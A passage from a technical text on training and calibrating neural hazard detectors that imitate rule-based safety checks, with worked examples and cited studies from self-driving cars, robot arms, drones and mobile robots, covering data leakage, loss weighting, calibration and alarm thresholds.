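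The diffusion method found fewer crashes than the stress-testing agent, but it may be the better source of training data. The agent's crashes were repetitive and fell into three patterns, while the diffusion method's were more varied and came from more likely sensor errors. The diffusion method also produced ten near misses, in which time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds without a crash. Near misses are valuable because they give a detector examples of situations that are dangerous but cause no harm.

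Another option is to search for scenarios near the rule's boundary. In the running example, the gap between the cars closes at 8 m/s, so the label from the 3-second rule changes at a gap of 24 m. Scenarios with gaps of 22 to 26 m would teach the detector where that threshold is, but would not show whether the threshold is right.

For that, the search has to look for the point at which a crash becomes unavoidable. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, started from the RSS safe distance but found it too cautious for this purpose, because it excludes many near-crashes that a driver could still avoid. They removed the reaction time and assumed the hardest possible braking. If both cars in the example can brake at 8 m/s², the limit for braking alone is

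(20² − 12²) ÷ (2 × 8) = 16 m

The full method also allows for steering. A second network learns to predict when the driving software will crash, and the search looks for scenes where a crash is likely but still avoidable. This raised collision rates by 6.2 percentage points while keeping the scenes physically possible. Such scenes are useful for a hazard detector because a crash in one is a driving failure that a timely warning might have prevented.

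Searches get harder as scenarios vary along more dimensions. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests self-driving systems, already use related methods and named the number of dimensions as a key limitation.

### When the outcome is a poor label

A simulated outcome is only as realistic as the behaviour that led to it. *Crash to Not Crash* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2019) collected crashes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V by making nearby cars drive out of control. In 72 hours, one computer recorded 7,720 accident scenes and 3,661 scenes without an accident. A car counted as dangerous in the moments before it hit the player's car.

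The researchers found these labels very noisy. In one scene, a car was labelled "dangerous" because it later crashed, even though it was following its lane and gave no sign that it was about to swerve. They replaced the labels with a rule that predicted each car's path from its exact position, speed, acceleration and turn rate, taken from the game, with acceleration and turn rate held constant. The rule marked a car as dangerous only if its predicted path crossed the player's.

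When the rule's label replaced the label based on the outcome, the detector's score for ranking dangerous cars above safe ones in real dashcam videos rose from 0.9086 to 0.9154, where 0.5 is chance. The gain is small and the test had 61 accident scenes, so this is weak evidence that the rule's labels were better. The evidence for using simulated data is stronger, since the same network scored 0.8730 when trained on the small set of real videos.

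A swerve that nobody could predict is still a hazard, so these relabelled cases would make bad reference labels. Repeated simulation gives a fairer label than either "safe" or "dangerous". If the car swerves in 3 of 100 runs from the same starting point, its risk is 3%. Human review is another option. *DriveMRP* (2025) labelled simulated driving automatically and then had people screen the results, which left about 10,000 samples.

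A more recent way to simulate bad outcomes is with a world model, a network that learns from recorded video to predict what a camera will show next. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two of these on dashcam footage from just before real crashes, and they often predicted no collision. Their training videos almost always ended safely, because drivers usually resolve a conflict before it becomes a crash. A developer who labelled outcomes in such a simulator would mark hazardous scenes as safe, and generating more scenes would add more wrong labels. The researchers trained a new model on routine driving plus 6,194 clips of real crashes, and it predicted collisions more faithfully.

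### Hazards the simulator does not contain

Better sampling can't produce a hazard that the simulator can't represent. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. An agent trained there will keep driving when an ambulance approaches, because it never learned to pull over.

A rule tested in that simulator and a detector trained in it will share the gap, just as they would share the missing condition for knives. No simulated scenario will make either one fail, so comparing them later cannot reveal the gap.

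Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a blind spot by what the agent can distinguish. Let s be a situation as the agent perceives it and π(s) the action it takes. Then s is a blind spot if

A(r, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real situation r that looks like s to the agent

where A is 1 when the action is unacceptable. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), a longer study by the same researchers, the agent can't tell an ambulance from a big white car. Driving on is fine for the car and wrong for the ambulance, so the situation is a blind spot.

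One bad result proves that a blind spot exists, but good results can't rule one out, however many there are. For example, if 1 in 1,000 big white vehicles is an ambulance, there is a 61% chance of seeing 500 in a row with no ambulance among them.

Adding ambulances to the simulator is not enough, because the rule also needs a condition for them and the detector needs inputs that distinguish them from white cars. The researchers instead relied on an expert who could see the real situation and who corrected the agent or demonstrated the task. A model then learned where blind spots were likely, so that the agent could ask for help there. This assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive, such as a vehicle's size or colour. The researchers tested the approach in two games, so its value on real roads is unproven.

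Known gaps are easier to deal with. The crashes that Kim and colleagues collected include no sudden stops, although their real test videos do. SafeFall is unreliable on stairs and ledges, and *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) has since trained a fall-safety policy with a depth camera on uneven ground. People knew about both gaps because they had looked at real crashes or real terrain.

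### Keeping near-copies out of the test set

One simulated run produces many nearly identical cases. In the car example, consecutive frames differ by only a few pixels. If developers assign frames at random to training and test sets, almost every test frame will have a near-copy in the training set, so the detector can score well by memorizing scenarios.

*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of images of discarded computer hardware, measures the problem with a leakage rate:

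L = test images with a near-copy in training ÷ all test images

A random split gave 0.75. Keeping each group of near-copies together gave 0.

For simulated hazards, each group should contain a whole scenario and every variant made from it. If a developer restarts one scenario with the car ahead braking and again with it turning off the road, both versions belong in the same set. The simplest way to ensure this is to split the original scenarios first and create variants afterwards. Meng and colleagues kept whole runs together, and *FLINT* (2026) did the same with recordings from an off-road vehicle.

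Splitting frames by time does not fully prevent leakage between training and test data. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three splits on an image-processing task. Quality was 17.65 decibels when the test frames were chosen at random, 17.28 when they came later in the same scenes as the training frames, and 16.16 when they came from new scenes. The later frames still showed the same characters, materials and lighting as the training frames.

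Test scores can also be inflated when training and test scenes come from the same places. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in a standard driving benchmark lie within 4 m of a training scene. They retrained the models so that training and test areas did not overlap, then compared the old and new versions on scenes that neither had trained on. The new versions scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower on a 100-point driving score for models with cameras or other sensors, and 1.5 points lower for a model without sensors. For the model with the largest drop, the difference was 6.9 points in places where an original training drive had passed and 0.7 elsewhere. Developers who use a few simulated maps should therefore keep at least one only for testing.

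Leakage can also lead developers to stop training at the wrong time. In *Protocol before progress* (2026), a model that predicted ships' routes appeared to improve until epoch 29 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) when the same ships were in both the training and validation sets. On ships it had never seen, it performed best at epoch 14. The final test needs a third set, because choosing the version that scores best on one set makes that score too high. Wulfe and colleagues kept their simulated training and validation runs separate, but they reported the best validation score from each training run.

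The effect of grouping varies. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), random splits scored only 0.017 higher than grouped splits on average across five repetitions, with a spread of 0.038, and in one repetition the grouped split scored higher. Grouping takes little extra work, though, and developers can't know in advance how much leakage will matter.

The same grouping applies to error bars. Poh and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling whole drives, because scenes from the same drive are related. A test set of 1,000 frames from 20 scenarios may support conclusions only slightly firmer than 20 independent cases would.

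## Training the detector to reproduce the rule

Once the rule has labelled the scenarios, training adjusts the network until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. A formula called the loss measures the mismatch. For yes-or-no labels the usual loss is cross-entropy, and developers can add a heavier weight on misses. For one case, the weighted loss is

L = −[w × y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

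Here y is the rule's label (1 for hazardous, 0 for safe), p is the detector's score, w is the weight on hazardous cases, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term applies only to cases labelled hazardous and penalises low scores, while the second applies only to cases labelled safe and penalises high scores. The penalty grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong label.

In the running example (a 20 m gap closing at 8 m/s), the time to collision is 2.5 seconds, so the 3-second rule gives y = 1. Suppose the detector's score is 0.3 and w is 5:

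L = −5 × ln 0.3 = 5 × 1.204 = 6.02

A score of 0.7 on a safe case would be equally bad, but its loss would be only 1.20. Training changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce the average loss over a batch of cases, then repeats this with the next batch. Once the score on the hazardous case reaches 0.9, its loss is down to 0.53.

The weight also changes what a score means. Suppose a group of cases look identical to the detector, and the rule marks 20% of them hazardous. Without the weight, the score with the lowest average loss is 0.2. With a weight of 5, it is

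(5 × 0.2) ÷ (5 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.56

A score of 0.56 then means a 20% chance that the rule would raise an alarm, and the developers have to correct for this during calibration.

A weight can also apply only to dangerous mistakes. Cai and Liu (2026), in *A Physics-Informed Collision Learning Framework for Collaborative Robot Motion Generation*, trained a network to predict the distance between two robot arms. Their loss is the size of the error, multiplied by an extra factor if the network predicts a gap where the arms actually touch or overlap. Picking joint positions at random gave them too few dangerous cases, with the arms overlapping or within 5 cm of each other in only 0.64% of positions. They raised this share to over 98% by keeping only positions that filled gaps in the data.

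### Copying an exact geometric check

A rule is easiest to copy when it depends only on the present moment and uses inputs that the detector also has. Collision checks for robot arms meet both conditions. A program that plans an arm's path has to test thousands of positions, and exact geometric tests are slow, so researchers train networks to predict the results. The survey *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) describes several such networks.

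In *Improving Machine Learning-Based Robot Self-Collision Checking with Input Positional Encoding*, Kulecki and Belter (2025) trained networks to predict from six joint angles whether an arm would hit the robot it was mounted on. They used a million labelled positions, half of them collisions, and an unweighted cross-entropy loss. Their best small network agreed with the exact check on 97.1% of test positions. The fastest agreed on about 95% and ran 6.6 times as fast as the check. They note that missed collisions are far more serious than false alarms on a real robot, but report only overall accuracy.

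*Neural Collision Clearance Estimator for Fast Robot Motion Planning* (Kew, Ichter and colleagues, 2019) reports both kinds of error. Its network, ClearanceNet, takes the positions of the robot and nearby objects and predicts the robot's distance to the nearest object. A position counts as a collision if the predicted distance is below a threshold.

| Environment | Accuracy | Misses | False alarms |
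|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms and a block | 95.5% | 8% | 3% |
| Two arms and a model of R2D2 | 96.0% | 6% | 3% |
| One arm and three movable objects | 91.4% | 11% | 7% |
| Arms on moving bases | 96.3% | 5% | 3% |
| Fetch robot among shelves | 95.1% | 3% | 17% |

The Fetch robot's figures are consistent with each other only if roughly 85% of its test positions were collisions. Accuracy for the Fetch looks similar to that for the other robots, although the detector raised a false alarm on about one in six safe positions.

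ClearanceNet was up to 845 times as fast as the exact check in large batches, but the gain for the whole planning task was much smaller. Average planning time fell from 599 to 417 seconds for the Fetch robot and rose slightly for the arms on moving bases. These times include an exact check of the finished path and repairs wherever the network had missed a collision. A hazard detector that stands in for privileged state has no such backup, because the exact check can't run in deployment.

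Yes-or-no labels are hard to learn near the rule's limit. In the car example, the label flips at a gap of 24 m, so gaps of 23.9 m and 24.1 m get opposite labels even though the images are almost the same. One remedy is to average the labels of similar cases. For a gap of 23 m, the similar cases might be all gaps from 21 to 25 m. The rule marks three quarters of that range hazardous, so the averaged label is 0.75.

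*End-to-end deep learning-based framework for path planning and collision checking* (Ghafarian Tamizi, Honari and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of label on robot arms that pick objects out of a bin. Averaged labels cut planning time by 6–8% and raised the share of successful plans in all three test environments, from 90.2% to 93.4%, from 89.8% to 92.2% and from 88.2% to 89.8%. These gains are small for 500 queries per environment, and the study does not report misses and false alarms separately. *SIGN* (2025), a study of drones with depth cameras, found that a network trained only on yes-or-no collision labels predicted poorly because its scores did not rise smoothly as the drone approached an obstacle. An equal mix of yes-or-no and distance-based labels worked better.

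Averaging can mislabel safe positions in tight spaces. If an arm fits into a narrow gap but would collide in most nearby positions, the averaged label for the safe position is "mostly hazardous". A detector that learns this label perfectly will disagree with the rule there. Developers who use averaged labels should keep the rule's original labels for the later comparison.

### Predicting a hazard before it happens

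Developers can train a detector to predict harm before it happens by changing the labels, without changing the loss. They run a scenario to the end, find the moment of harm, and label every step within the horizon before it as hazardous. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a 2-second horizon and a collision at step 50, steps 30 to 49 are hazardous. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) trains a collision detector for a self-driving car in this way, using cross-entropy on labels that record whether the car collides within the next k planning steps.

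This gives step 30 the same label as step 49, while step 29 counts as safe. Ju and colleagues, working on four-legged robots, make this cutoff less abrupt by also using the number of steps until the first violation and discounting violations further ahead. They combine the predictions of several networks into one cautious estimate, because a single network can be overconfident in unfamiliar states.

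A label can also cover every possible future instead of one simulated run. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) marked a state as hazardous if the system could reach an unsafe state from it within a time limit. The labels came from a model checker, a program that tries to prove whether the system can reach an unsafe state in that time. Across six simulated systems, the best networks matched the labels on 99.25% to 99.98% of test states and took about a millisecond per state. In the worst system, the hazardous states that the network missed made up 0.33% of all test states. The researchers searched for missed states, retrained the network on them, and also tried adjusting the threshold. This tuning reduced the worst figure to 0.15%. Both figures are shares of all test states, so the share of hazardous states missed is higher.

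#### Learning from later predictions

Outcome labels treat a narrow escape the same as an uneventful drive. Temporal-difference learning gets more out of each run by using the network's later predictions as training targets for its earlier ones. Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch (2024), in *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning*, call their version CollisionPro. Their network has 20 outputs, which give the probability of a collision within 0.1 seconds, within 0.2 seconds, and so on up to 2 seconds. In its simplest form, the target for the probability of a collision within i steps is

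target = r + p′

where r is 1 if the car collides in the next step and 0 otherwise, and p′ is the prediction made one step later for the remaining i − 1 steps. After a collision, p′ is 0.

Suppose the network predicts a 30% chance of a collision within 2 seconds. One step later, no collision has occurred, but the network predicts a 40% chance of one in the remaining 1.9 seconds. That 40% becomes the target for the first prediction. If training closes a tenth of the gap, the first prediction rises to 31%. Over many runs, the warning spreads backwards from the collisions to the moments that led to them. Errors spread backwards too, so the researchers blended targets computed from one to ten steps ahead and checked the final predictions against actual outcomes.

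The network was trained on 2,000 simulated drives among reckless traffic, 744 of which ended in a collision. Samples related to collisions were drawn ten times as often as the others but given a tenth of the weight. This exposes the network to more collisions without pushing its probabilities upwards, as a heavier weight on misses would.

The table gives the share of 50 new collisions that the 2-second output detected, by threshold and by time before impact.

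| Time before collision | Threshold 0.0125 | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.4 s | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.8–1.2 s | 98% | 88% | 72% |
| 1.6–2.0 s | 88% | 66% | 38% |

Steinecker and colleagues give no false alarm rate. They argue that an uneventful drive does not contradict a predicted risk of, say, 5%. That is true of a single drive, but a developer who wants to block actions at a threshold of 0.0125 needs to know how often safe driving exceeds it.

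*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses temporal-difference learning to train a network that predicts whether an option, a ready-made behaviour that lasts several steps, will be safe. The network can learn from data collected under any policy for choosing options, so developers can train it before the agent starts to learn its task.

Developers also have to choose which event the network predicts. If r is 1 when the rule raises an alarm, the network learns to predict the rule's future alarms and inherits the rule's errors. If r is 1 when the simulator records a collision, the network learns to predict collisions rather than copy the rule, so some of its disagreements with the rule will arise only because the two have different targets.

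### Pre-training in one grid and learning in others

Entezami and colleagues, whose study comes closest to the whole method, labelled states by looking back from collisions. In the pre-training phase, an agent spent 4,000 episodes in a 10 × 10 grid with a goal and an obstacle that moved up and down. It explored heavily, with an exploration rate of 0.6, so many of its moves were random. A hand-written function l measured the distance between agent and obstacle. For each state, the researchers then took the smallest distance over that state and the next two:

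V(s₀) = min(l(s₀), l(s₁), l(s₂))

A state counted as hazardous if its value was negative, which meant a collision within two steps. An ordinary distance is never negative, so the function must subtract some margin, which the paper does not specify. Because the labels came from an agent that often moved at random, they mark places where random exploration is dangerous, though a careful agent might pass through some of them safely.

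The classifier's inputs included the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them, none of which depends on the size or layout of the grid. The researchers tried five types of classifier, including a simple neural network, and chose a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. It classified 92% of states correctly. Its F1 score was 0.83 or 0.77, depending on whether Q-learning or SARSA, two standard learning algorithms, had produced the data.

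The researchers then trained new agents in three 15 × 15 grids, each with a moving obstacle and five blocked cells. When the classifier marked a state hazardous, a hand-written safe policy took over. This policy made the agent wait if the obstacle was approaching and move out of the way if the agent was in the obstacle's path. The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over 20 runs of 2,000 episodes.

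| Grid | Q-learning alone | Q-learning with detector | SARSA alone | SARSA with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

In the first grid, Q-learning agents with the detector had about 124 collisions per run, compared with 574 without it. The agents with the detector also reached the goal more often in all six comparisons.

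The detector may not explain all of the benefit, because only the safe policy could wait. Agents without that policy had to turn or move forward at every step, even with the obstacle right in front of them. A fairer baseline would have let them wait too. It would also have been useful to test a plain distance rule as the trigger for the safe policy. The rule could have run in the new grids because the exact distance was available there. The study shows that a detector trained in one grid can be useful in others, but it doesn't show that the detector is better than a rule.

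### Training a camera to stand in for exact positions

The detector in the car example has less information than the rule, since it receives only camera frames while the rule uses exact positions. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem on a wheeled robot that moves around people. Its "teacher" is a program that uses a control barrier function, a check that lets a safety margin shrink only slowly near zero. The program takes the action that a navigation policy proposes and returns the closest action that passes the check. The "student" is a neural network that learns to return the same action from three camera frames, the robot's speed and the proposed action.

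The student therefore learns corrected actions and produces no hazard score, so developers have no score to calibrate and no alarm threshold to set. They can only infer an alarm from how much the student changes an action. But the same data could train a detector if developers labelled a proposed action hazardous whenever the teacher changed it.

Yoo and colleagues limited the teacher to information the student could get from its camera images. Suppose a person is hidden just outside the camera's view. A teacher with access to the person's position would brake, but it would drive on in another run with identical images and no person. The student's loss is the squared difference between its action and the teacher's, so for those images it would learn the average, a partial braking that is wrong in both runs. The restricted teacher responds only to obstacles in the camera's field of view, and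 to a person only if they were in view in at least one of the three frames. It estimates the person's current position and speed from the last sighting.

That estimate is inaccurate when the person turns or speeds up, so the researchers added a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty. Removing the margin increased the share of simulated trials in which the robot hit a person from 7.3% to 12.1% under the teacher and from 10.8% to 15.3% under the student.

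Restricting a rule in this way makes it easier to learn, but the rule then misses some hazards. If the 3-second rule ignored vehicles that the camera can't see, both the rule and the detector would miss a car hidden behind a lorry. Saving the unrestricted rule's result for every case as well would be sensible, because developers could then count the hazards that the camera can't show.

The recorded runs contained only one proposed action for each moment. The researchers added others, some close to the recorded action, some from anywhere in the robot's range and some near the limit where the teacher starts to intervene. The teacher then gave the correct response to each one without further simulation. This turned about 1.5 million examples per location into 12 million. Adding actions alone lowered the success rate from 72.2% to 69.7%, and pooling data from three navigation policies alone gave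 70.7%. Doing both raised the rate to 74.0%, so the two steps seem to help only when combined, although the differences are small.

Because the teacher rarely intervenes, a student network can achieve a low loss by ignoring the images and passing every proposed action through. To discourage this, the researchers also trained the network to predict from the images alone whether a person was in view. Before deployment, they removed the part of the network that made this prediction. They did not test training without this extra task or with an unrestricted teacher, so the separate effects of the task and the restriction are unknown.

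The simulated results cover three navigation policies in three locations, with 100 trials for each combination.

| Result | No filter | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 48.9% | 74.0% | 76.8% |
| Hit a person | 21.6% | 10.8% | 7.3% |
| Hit a fixed obstacle | 25.4% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Ran out of time | 4.1% | 12.1% | 14.7% |

On the physical robot, collisions fell from 51 in 90 episodes without the filter to 19 in 90 with it, and successful episodes rose from 37 to 62. The people in these tests had not appeared in the training data, but the locations had. The researchers trained a separate student for each location, using a realistic 3D reconstruction of it, so the results provide little evidence of how well a student would work in a new location.

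### What agreement with the rule leaves open

The teacher hit a person in 7.3% of simulated trials, and a student that copied it perfectly would do the same. Testing the student on held-out scenarios can't expose this kind of error if the rule also supplies the test labels.

Kulecki and Belter compared the exact check on a detailed model of the robot with the same check on a simplified model made of boxes, cylinders and similar shapes. The simplified check was right on 94.7% of positions and raised false alarms because simple shapes enclose empty space. A network that learned from the simplified check could score 100% against that check on held-out positions and still be wrong 5.3% of the time. If all those errors were false alarms, they would affect about one in ten safe positions, because half of the positions in the data were safe.

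Measuring agreement with the rule can penalize a detector for improving on it. For example, time to collision marks the two cars that are 20 m apart and both travelling at 20 m/s as safe. If the brake lights of the car ahead come on, a detector trained on many closing gaps that began with brake lights may mark the case as hazardous. If the car ahead is braking hard, the detector is right, but the test records an error because the detector disagrees with the rule.

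The value of agreement therefore depends on the rule. An exact geometric check nearly defines the harm, since two overlapping shapes are a collision if they are modelled correctly, so 97% agreement with this check means nearly 97% accuracy. Time to collision is a guess about how two drivers will behave, so 97% agreement with it means only that the detector usually reproduces that guess.

High agreement on new scenarios still shows that the detector's inputs contain enough information to reproduce the rule and that the network did more than memorise its training cases. Low agreement may mean that the camera doesn't capture what the rule measures, or that the training data contain too few cases near the limit. To find out whether the rule was right, developers need reference labels, which they can get by letting the held-out scenarios continue and recording whether a crash follows.

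## Setting the alarm threshold and calibrating the scores

The detector gives each case a score from 0 to 1, and the developers have to decide which scores raise an alarm. That is easier if a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of a hazard, but networks tend to give scores too close to 0 or 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests this happens because a network that already classifies almost every training case correctly can still reduce its loss by making its scores more extreme. In one of the paper's image classifiers, the test error rate fell from 29% to 27% during a stage of training in which the probabilities got worse.

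### Comparing scores with labels

To check calibration, developers group held-out cases by score and compare the average score in each group with the share of cases labelled hazardous. Plotting these two values against each other gives a reliability diagram, in which a calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. The table makes the same comparison for an invented detector that gives only five different scores, using 1,000 held-out cases labelled by the rule.

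| Score | Cases | Share the rule marked hazardous | Gap | Score after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 400 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 100 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.875 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

0.4 × 0.11 + 0.2 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.112

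Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap, here 0.14, when the stakes are high. For a hazard detector, the direction of the gap matters too. The first row is the worrying one because its scores are too low. They implied about 8 hazardous cases out of 400, but the rule marked 52.

Temperature scaling corrects the scores by dividing the network's raw output, z = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by a constant T and turning the result back into a score. The developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out cases. In the example, T is 2. A score of 0.9 has a z of 2.20, half of that is 1.10, and the new score is 0.75. The expected calibration error falls to about 0.008.

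*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling doesn't change a classifier's accuracy. It also keeps the cases in the same order, so it doesn't help a developer who sets the threshold by counting misses and false alarms on held-out data. Calibration matters when the developer calculates the threshold from how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, or when a penalty grows with the score.

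Temperature scaling can't repair every distortion. In the earlier example, a training weight of 5 on hazardous cases raised a score from 0.2 to 0.56. Dividing z by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5, so no temperature can bring 0.56 down to 0.2. Platt scaling can, because it replaces z with az + b and fits both a and b. Here a = 1 and b = −ln 5 give 0.2. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling also failed to correct the scores of class-weighted tree models that predicted which telephone customers would leave.

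### Current methods for calibration

In the largest recent comparison, methods slightly more flexible than temperature scaling also performed better. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. For yes-or-no problems, the best on average were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling of the raw output and beta calibration, which all fit a smooth curve with a few parameters. On the 13 image tests, which are closest to a camera-based detector, Platt scaling came first and the uncorrected networks did worse than most of the methods.

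Calibration can also make scores worse. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, found that beta calibration improved the log-loss (the unweighted cross-entropy) in 67% of their tests on tabular data, and Platt scaling improved it in 50%. Some of the strongest models got worse after calibration. Developers should therefore compare the original and calibrated scores on cases that they used for neither training nor calibration.

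Expected calibration error is a poor measure for that comparison. The rule marked 39% of the cases in the table hazardous, so a detector that gave every case a score of 0.39 would have an error of zero without distinguishing hazardous cases from safe ones. Manokhin and Grønhaug ranked 21 classifiers on a related measure, and a classifier that always predicted the average came first. Berta and colleagues report expected calibration error only as a diagnostic and rank methods by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between score and label, so lower is better. In the example, the Brier score is 0.168 before temperature scaling and 0.155 after it, compared with 0.238 for the detector that always gives 0.39.

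Correct scores can also look wrong when a group is small. Ten cases with a correct score of 0.1 will contain one hazard on average, but two or more 26% of the time. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) proposes statistical tests that allow for this chance variation and return a pass or a fail. The tests can be one-sided, rejecting overconfident forecasts and accepting cautious ones. Valentin designed them for forecasts of quantities such as temperature or a robot's position. An equivalent test for a hazard detector would fail it only when hazards are more common than its scores imply.

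High accuracy also doesn't guarantee good calibration in guard models, the classifiers that flag unsafe text sent to or from a language model. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate, but their probabilities were less reliable than those of LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average calibration error (0.0875). The study also counted wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, which a moderate change of threshold won't fix.

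### Calibrated to the rule or to the world

All of these methods make scores match whatever labels the developers supply. If the labels come from the rule, a calibrated score of 0.9 means that the rule fires in 90% of such cases. How often harm follows is a separate matter. Let r be the chance that the rule fires, a the share of cases that are real hazards when it fires, and b the share when it is silent. Then

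P(hazard) = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose r is 0.9, a is 0.8 and b is 0.02:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.722

So if a detector is perfectly calibrated against the rule, only 72% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are hazardous. A score of 0 instead understates the risk, since the rule misses some hazards and 2% of the cases with that score are hazardous.

The calculation assumes that a and b are the same at every score. This is doubtful for the 3-second rule, which fires both for a car 2.9 seconds from a collision and for one 0.5 seconds away, although the first has more time to brake and is therefore less likely to crash. Most cases with scores near 0.5 will be close to the cutoff, where a is probably lower than average and b higher.

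Developers can avoid the assumption by fitting Platt scaling to the outcomes of the held-out scenarios instead of the rule's labels. This takes more scenarios because collisions are rarer than alarms. The scores calibrated to the rule are also worth keeping because they show how surprising a given disagreement with the rule is.

### Correcting for oversampled hazards

A detector trained on a simulator's output has usually seen far more hazards than it will meet in service. The correction is easiest in odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p). By Bayes' rule,

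odds of a hazard given the input = odds before seeing the input × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the input is among hazardous cases than among safe ones. Adding hazards to the training data changes the prior odds of a hazard but not the likelihood ratio, provided the mix of hazards stays the same.

Take a score of 0.9 from a detector trained on data that were half hazardous. The odds are 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and the odds before seeing the input were 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If one case in 1,000 is hazardous in service, the odds there are

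(1 ÷ 999) × 9 = 0.009

which is a probability of about 0.9%. A score that looked like near-certainty turns out to mean a hazard in about one case in 112.

If the developers oversampled tailgating but not cut-ins, a single correction factor isn't enough. They need the importance weights described earlier or a calibration set with the natural mix of events.

The same arithmetic shows what an alarm is worth. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use it for a monitor on robots whose movements come from a network that reads camera images and written instructions. If the monitor catches at least a share β of failures, raises false alarms on at most a share α of successes, and a share π of all runs fail, then

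P(failure given an alarm) ≥ πβ ÷ (πβ + (1 − π)α)

With β at 0.9 and α at 0.05, at least 82% of alarms are real when one run in five fails, but that minimum falls to 1.8% when one run in 1,000 fails. A monitor can therefore look better just because it was tested on robots that fail often.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

With a probability of real harm in hand, the threshold follows from two costs. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that an alarm always prevents the harm. Staying silent costs pM on average and raising an alarm costs (1 − p)F. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

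p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is a 1% chance of a hazard. The case that scored 0.9 has a 0.9% chance of being a hazard, so it is just below the threshold. On that detector's uncorrected scale, the threshold is 0.91. A developer who applied a threshold of 0.01 to the uncorrected scores would get an alarm on almost every case.

Sometimes no threshold works. In the example where the rule missed 2% of silent cases, the chance of a hazard never drops below 2%, so every case would exceed a 1% threshold. The developers would need better labels or more informative inputs, because the scores don't separate the hazards that the rule misses from ordinary driving.

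The harm from detector errors is hard to estimate in reinforcement learning. In Krasowski and Althoff's ship simulations, blocking actions greatly reduced performance when the check was added after training, but had little effect when the agents had trained with it. F therefore depends on when the detector is added, and a developer can't measure it fully until the agent has trained.

### Bounding the miss rate with few hazards

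Developers who can't put a number on the harm from a miss can choose an acceptable miss rate instead. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for turning such a target into a threshold. Suppose the developers have 19 held-out hazards and set the threshold at the lowest score among them. The detector then misses a new hazard only if that hazard scores below all 19. If the new hazard is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, the chance of a miss is 1 in 20, or 5%. This argument holds for any detector, however bad its scores are.

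*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds warning systems this way. Its algorithm needs more than 1/ε − 1 examples of hazards to keep the miss rate below ε. In practice, about 1.5/ε − 1 examples were enough to also keep false alarms low, which is 29 for a miss rate below 5%.

They tested it on recorded city driving, where a hazard meant that another road user actually came too close, using a distance measure that counted objects straight ahead as nearer. The warning score was the distance forecast by an existing motion predictor. With 50 to 70 hazards for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the bound and the false alarm rate was generally well below 1%. On a second task, predicting whether a robot's grasp would fail, the false alarm rate was 11% at a 5% miss rate and 4% at a 10% miss rate. When the researchers replaced the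 grasp scores with random numbers, the bound still held, but the system raised an alarm on 90% to 95% of the good grasps.

Only the hazards affect the threshold, so adding or removing safe cases doesn't weaken the bound. This suits simulated data, where hazards are far more common than in real use, but the kinds of hazard still have to match those in real use.

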